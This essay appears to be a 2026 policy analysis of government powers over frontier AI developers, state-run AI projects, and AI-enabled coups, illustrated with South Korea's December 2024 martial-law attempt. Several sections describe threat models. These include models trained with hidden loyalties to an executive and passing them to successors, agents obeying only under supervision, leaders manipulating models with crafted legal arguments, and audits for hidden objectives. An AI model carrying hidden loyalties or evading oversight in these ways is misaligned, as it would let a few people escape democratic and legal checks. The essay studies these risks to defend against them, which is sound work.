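The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In the accord of September 29, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed with President Trump on internal controls and outside audits, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", but the appointment cannot by itself give Clayton authority over private laboratories. As the 1952 steel seizure case showed, a president usually needs a statute to control private industry. The government's harshest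 act against a developer in 2026, designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, concerned what the Pentagon and its contractors could buy.

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

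California can demand more information about developers' internal work than its incident rule suggests. The largest developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). But the statute, reproduced by CounselStack, exempts these summaries and the incident reports from the state's public records law. The exemption protects trade secrets and may encourage frankness, but it also prevents the public from learning whether OpenAI's summaries warned the state of the trouble the company noticed in May. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

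The maximum fines also differ greatly. California's is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, while the EU's would be $600 million for a company with worldwide revenue of $20 billion. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its search for past incidents, so California's maximum fine would equal about two days of that spending.

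**European Union.** The European Commission has the widest powers of any democratic authority in the table, but it acquired them only after both incidents. Its rules apply mainly to models already on the European market, and the law largely exempts research and testing before that point. The attack on Hugging Face involved one released and one unreleased OpenAI model, so the Commission's authority over such a test could be disputed. As of early October 2026, the Commission was not publicly known to have ordered any developer to restrict or withdraw a frontier model.

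**China.** Chinese regulators regularly use their power over the release of AI services. Under rules from 2023, companies must file many public AI services with the government and pass a security assessment. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after winning approval. The government can also direct companies informally, through Communist Party committees inside them and through small state shareholdings that carry special rights. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying an Nvidia chip.

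This gives Chinese officials more control over release than American officials have. But it is not civilian control, because voters cannot remove those officials and courts rarely overrule them on matters the party considers important. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so the formal rules are weakest for internal tests in China too.

### Binding powers or voluntary restraint

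Supporters of binding powers can point out that under voluntary disclosure in 2026, OpenAI told the Australian government late and decided which questions outsiders could ask about the July attack. A voluntary system also puts the most cooperative companies at a disadvantage because, as Arnold and Llerena note, those that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that withhold it. A duty to disclose that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage. By the autumn OpenAI was asking for one. Kwon said a reporting rule would set "clear expectations", and Fortune (2026) reported the company's public request for a stronger SB 53 a month after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, so its change of mind suggests that a large developer can tolerate at least some binding rules, though they may be harder on a small one.

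That earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, after eight members of Congress from California called the dangers "hypothetical". Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, now says it would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress when he said so and had a bill to defend. But its audit requirement would have begun in January 2026, so outsiders might have examined OpenAI's test environment before the attack. Representative Ro Khanna opposed SB 1047 and does not regret opposing it, because he thinks a federal institute should do this work.

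Critics of binding powers reply that officials do not understand the technology well enough to use them. Services Australia's handling of the email partly supports these critics. Its security team took five days to confirm the weakness, and nobody there thought to tell the country's AI specialists until an aide asked. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test models and investigate incidents under its November plan. Arnold and Llerena, who favor stronger laws, concede that American states often lack the resources and expertise to handle threats to national security.

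This objection is much weaker against reporting than against orders to halt. An agency needs little expertise to receive a notice, send it to the right people and warn other possible victims. Reading the reports would also build its expertise, which would increase its real authority. Withholding reports because officials lack expertise would keep them from gaining it. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to train further is much harder, and an agency would need its own specialists or outside auditors it can trust to do it.

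Opponents also fear delay. Australia's opposition welcomed the November plan but wanted safeguards that "promote rather than stifle innovation". A badly designed reporting duty could even make testing worse. If a company must report only what a risk assessment reveals, and no law says how thorough the assessment must be, it can test less and have less to report. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for testing. They would also let companies send a brief notice during an emergency and a full report later, so that engineers can deal with the breach first. For most events they prefer periodic reports, because these would not give companies a reason to rush tests just before a release.

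An order to halt could do more damage than a reporting rule, and officials have less practice writing such orders. In October OpenAI was using its own AI models to search about 50 petabytes of records for earlier break-ins, and it had informed more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents. If a government had responded to the Medicare breach by banning all use of OpenAI's most capable models, it might have stopped that search and left other victims unaware. An order suspending only a particular kind of test until outsiders had checked its containment would have avoided this, but to write it, officials would have needed to know which tests OpenAI was running.

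## Government-run AI projects and AI-enabled coups

If a government owned the leading AI laboratory, its officials could directly check the records of what a model had done, give orders to the staff and switch the model off. They would have both the technology and the right to decide how to use it. But state ownership would also give the technology to the people who command the army and the police, which could make it easier for them to escape the legal limits on their power.

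### How the Manhattan Project used industry

Proposals for a state-run AI project usually take the Manhattan Project as their model. To build the atomic bomb, the Army bought the land, paid for and owned the factories, and hired companies to build and run them, rather than taking over existing companies. DuPont operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, Union Carbide ran one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory.

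DuPont worked on the Manhattan Project for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" for its profits in the First World War, and its directors did not want to repeat the experience. Other contractors charged ordinary fees; Tennessee Eastman, which ran a plant at Oak Ridge, received $22,500 a month, and more as it added machines. The government also took ownership of inventions made on the project and filed about 2,000 patent applications in secret. When DuPont left Hanford in 1946, General Electric took over the reactors. The government could change operators without losing the plant, so it did not depend heavily on either company.

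Secrecy stopped contractors from selling what they learned, but it also kept elected officials ignorant. In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, asked about the huge plant at Hanford. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to leave the matter alone, and he did. In early 1944 a few congressional leaders learned what the money was for. Truman got a full briefing only after he became president.

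### What carries over to AI

In 1942 no company owned a plutonium plant, so the Army could own the industry by building it. Today's AI companies already own their models, employ most of the people who can train the next ones, and own or rent the data centers. Buying them would be expensive. Anthropic's stock-market value of almost $2 trillion is about a thousand times what the Manhattan Project cost, or roughly fifty times after adjusting for inflation. If the government seized such a company instead, the Constitution would require compensation, and since the steel seizure case a president would usually need authority from Congress.

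The government could still copy the contractor model by building its own data centers and hiring companies to run them. Contractors already run most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. AI companies are less likely than DuPont to accept a nominal fee, because DuPont had many other products and little wish to stay in the atomic business, whereas models are most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Patents would matter less than ownership of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A contract would have to assign the weights to the state, but it could not assign the engineers' knowledge or stop them from resigning.

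### Calls for a state-led project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government-run project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He argued that no start-up could protect such a system from Chinese spies. He also argued that nobody should want a chief executive to command it, since elected government at least has courts, a legislature and an established chain of command. He expected the arrangement to be closer to the Pentagon's relationship with its aircraft makers than to outright nationalization.

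In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they would need. The recommendation was a few lines long and did not specify who would control the resulting system.

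In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which the order compared to the Manhattan Project. It told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies agreed to take part but kept ownership of their models and laboratories.

### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research organization Forethought called a rough research note, examines whether to merge Western AGI projects into one. Combining all Western computing power might speed up American development, and according to the note, a larger lead over China would then give the United States more room to slow down later, when the risks were greatest.

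But a single project could also provoke China, for example into blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* adds that politicians who had justified the project as a race would find it harder to pause, even if it had a bigger lead. One well-guarded laboratory would be harder to steal from, but spies would have more reason to try. Forethought found it very unclear which option was better overall, but tentatively guessed that centralizing would be worse because it would concentrate power.

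Some later Forethought work considers how a central project might limit that concentration. *An international project to develop AGI* offers a proposal with a draft treaty. *AGI and World Government* favors a project led by a coalition of democracies, with fixed voting shares and a time limit on the arrangement. It bases this view on the possibility that the first AGI project becomes something like a world government, and does not claim to settle the question for other scenarios.

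Foreign partners could object if the host country's leader tried to use the system against his own citizens. The Manhattan Project is a limited precedent. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States needed British consent to use the bomb against another country, and Britain gave it in July 1945. But the agreement was secret, and the Americans held the bombs, so Britain could not have enforced a refusal.

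### How AI could replace a plotter's helpers

An AI-enabled coup is an illegal seizure or extension of power in which AI systems do work that would otherwise need many people's cooperation. Ordinary coups sometimes need few active participants. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites a 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, that 60 soldiers carried out, and a 1981 coup in Ghana that took only 10. But the plotters still needed thousands of other soldiers to stay in their barracks.

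The simplest way for a leader to reduce this dependence is to have AI systems that openly obey him. His role as commander-in-chief gives him a respectable reason to ask for them. Engineers might train military robots to follow both the law and the president without settling which takes priority, and nobody would notice the omission until the president gave an illegal order.

A system could also have a hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues worry most about an executive at an AI company whose research staff are mostly AI systems. The executive could order them to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors until one of them controlled military equipment. With few human engineers left, the change might go unnoticed. A government official in charge of a state project could do the same.

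Exclusive access to the most capable AI models is dangerous even if the army has no robots. A small group with such access might use the models to plan a seizure of power, break into military networks or design weapons in secret. Exclusive access would also help the group hide loyalties from auditors with weaker models.

Replacing officers with obedient machines leaves fewer people who could refuse to take part in a coup. As a hypothetical example, suppose a plot needs eight officers to carry out their orders, and each is 80 percent likely to obey, independently of the others. The chance that all eight obey is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. If machines replace four of the officers, it rises to 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. If machines replace all eight, no officer remains who could refuse. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so their decisions are not independent, and one refusal can encourage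 others.

Davidson and colleagues wrote that all of this would require AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. They also thought that the hidden deception that researchers could train into models at that time was basic and easy to discover. They did not estimate how many leaders would attempt a coup. Openly obedient AI seems the most plausible danger, because it requires no conspiracy among engineers. Military AI systems already follow instructions while their operators make the legal judgments, so the danger would grow if armies removed the operators without changing the design.

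A single state project would worsen the other two dangers, because no outside laboratory would have the skill to check its models for hidden loyalties and the army would depend on one supplier for all its AI. Davidson and Hadshar also wrote Forethought's comparison of one project with several, so the two works are not independent support for this conclusion.

### South Korea, December 3, 2024

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol needed other people's cooperation to enforce martial law in 2024 and did not get enough of it. He declared martial law on television on the night of December 3, after the opposition-controlled National Assembly had blocked his bills and impeached several officials. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. But the constitution required the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demanded it,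 so Yoon had to keep the number voting to lift it below 151.

Special forces flew toward the Assembly by helicopter, but officers at the Capital Defense Command, which controlled the airspace, withheld clearance for about 40 minutes. Police closed the gates, and some lawmakers climbed the fence. The troops landed shortly before midnight, broke windows and entered the building, where staff had piled furniture against the doors.

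Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Kwak said he did not have his troops do it. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he also received an order to remove lawmakers, and that he told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, said he declined to help find politicians on an arrest list. Around 1 a.m., 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it at about 4:30.

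These officers testified after the attempt had failed, when they had good reason to emphasize their resistance. Yoon disputed their accounts, but the Constitutional Court accepted that he had ordered the removal of lawmakers. The court heard 16 witnesses, according to USALI's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. It attributed the speed of the vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who had carried out their duties passively.

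### What the courts found

The Constitutional Court held that it could review the declaration of martial law even though it was a highly political decision, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*. The court voted 8–0 on April 4, 2025, to remove Yoon from office, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*.

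On February 19, 2026, a Seoul district court sentenced former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol to life in prison. AP's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) reports the judge's finding that Yoon had sent soldiers and police in an attempt to seize the Assembly, arrest politicians and rule without checks for a "considerable" time. The judge based the finding of insurrection on Yoon's use of force to stop the Assembly from working, and did not treat every unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the judge did not want to deter presidents from lawfully commanding the army in an emergency.

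Yoon has appealed, arguing that he only meant to warn the opposition and that declaring martial law is not in itself an insurrection. The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) reports that the verdict is due on January 26, 2027. In a separate case, an appeals court sentenced him on December 4, 2026, to 23 years for sending drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law (Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026)). América TeVé's *Fiscal surcoreano pide la pena de muerte para el expresidente Yoon* reports that his lawyers said the flights were a response to North Korea's launch of thousands of trash-filled balloons.

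Yoon's bodyguards were more obedient at first. In January 2025 they turned back investigators who had come to arrest him, but most stood aside on the second attempt. The Supreme Court has since upheld a seven-year sentence that covers his use of the guards, according to ICTJ's *South Korea's Supreme Court Upholds Prison Sentence for Yoon* (2026).

### The same night with obedient machines

An automated system that accepted the army's authority would probably have cleared the helicopters at once. The special forces could then have arrived about 40 minutes earlier, when fewer lawmakers had reached the Assembly. If the forces inside had been robots that obeyed the president directly, he would not have needed Kwak or Cho to pass on his order. An AI system with access to phone records could have located the politicians on the arrest list without Hong's help.

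Even with robots, Yoon might have failed. Robots that broke through the barricades could have injured or killed lawmakers on camera, and civil servants, businesses and other army units might then have rejected his authority. Machines could replace these groups' cooperation only if they already did most of a country's work. His plan was also hasty, but people who could see what their orders would do caused most of the delays that gave the Assembly time to vote.

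The aftermath would have been different too. CBS News (2026) reported that the court convicted several former military and police officials along with Yoon. Those convictions give future officers a reason to refuse illegal orders, but fear of prison does not affect a machine. Investigators would also have had fewer witnesses, although complete records of instructions could be better evidence than officers' memories if the president could not erase them.

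### Machines that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them to break it. Under this proposal, the law would give agents duties but not the rights of a person. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents follow the law in this way before trusting them with official power.

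In Seoul, a law-following AI would have had a clear reason to refuse to drag lawmakers from the chamber, because the constitution gave them the power to end martial law. It would have had less clear grounds for refusing the earlier orders, because a president may declare martial law in some circumstances, and the courts took months to decide that Yoon had broken the law. A law-following AI pilot might well have flown the troops to the Assembly. The human officers who delayed the helicopters may have done more to protect the vote than strict legal obedience would have.

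A leader could also give the machine false information. Davidson and colleagues note that AI systems usually know less than people about their situation, and that a leader could use his own AI advisers to search for a legal argument that would get the machine to comply. Yoon had to persuade or pressure each commander separately, whereas an argument that worked on one copy of a model would probably work on every copy.

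Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks existing law can accommodate law-following AI agents but doubts that developers can make their obedience last. An agent might obey during tests and stop when supervision weakens. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, still call the technology only "plausibly desirable". Even an AI that refuses illegal orders unreliably would be better than one designed to obey any order, but it is not yet a good substitute for officers who can recognize a coup.

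### Shared authority and audits

Davidson and colleagues also want no single person to control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, and judges could have a veto. This resembles the rule that two officers must turn their keys to launch a nuclear missile, but both officers in a launch center work for the president. Yoon's defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, helped him carry out the martial-law attempt, so requiring Kim's signature would not have protected the Assembly. The second approval has to come from someone the leader cannot appoint or dismiss at will, such as a judge or the speaker of the legislature.

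One proposal for a central AI project would have the legislature approve senior appointments and removals, and let several companies sell access to the project's models. Presidents used a power in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to end the civilian custody of the bomb that the act had established, so the exceptions in a statute for an AI project would need as much attention as its main rule.

Audits for hidden loyalties have had one encouraging test. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could question the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, did not. The objective was fairly simple, and nobody tried to obstruct the teams. An executive or president hiding such a loyalty could deny auditors access, which is why Davidson and colleagues want independent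 auditors to be able to examine the training data and code as well as the model.

They also hoped that AI companies could write protections into government contracts, because a government cannot change a contract's terms on its own. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 weakens that hope by showing that a government can still punish a supplier for those terms. An "all lawful uses" clause does not require a model to help with a coup, but the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 Act could let the Pentagon treat a model's training to refuse illegal orders as a supply-chain risk.

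### Does refusal weaken lawful command?

Commanders need equipment they can rely on, but a machine that judges orders might refuse a lawful one in battle. An enemy could also try to trick it into refusing. If the supplier writes the rules the machine applies, a company gains influence over the army, which the Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking.

The simplest argument for letting military machines refuse plainly illegal orders is that human soldiers already have a duty to do so, and armies function. A machine that obeys every order would give commanders more power over it than they have over a soldier. But soldiers rarely have to use that duty, and machines could mistakenly refuse orders much more often. If an army's machines received 100,000 lawful orders a year and wrongly refused one in a thousand, there would be 100 mistaken refusals a year. If a president ordered a coup once in fifty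 years, there would be 5,000 mistaken refusals for every attempted coup.

The error rate matters much less if the machine checks only a few kinds of order, such as sending armed units into the legislature, a court or an election office, or arresting members of parliament. If an army gave ten lawful orders of this kind a year, the same error rate would produce one mistaken refusal in a century. The legislature could write the list, which would answer the objection about company lawyers. In doubtful cases the machine could hold the order until a second authority, such as a judge, confirmed it. A robot outside a parliament can usually wait ten minutes for that confirmation. Air-defense systems, which may have only seconds to fire, would not need the check because they cannot carry out orders of this kind.
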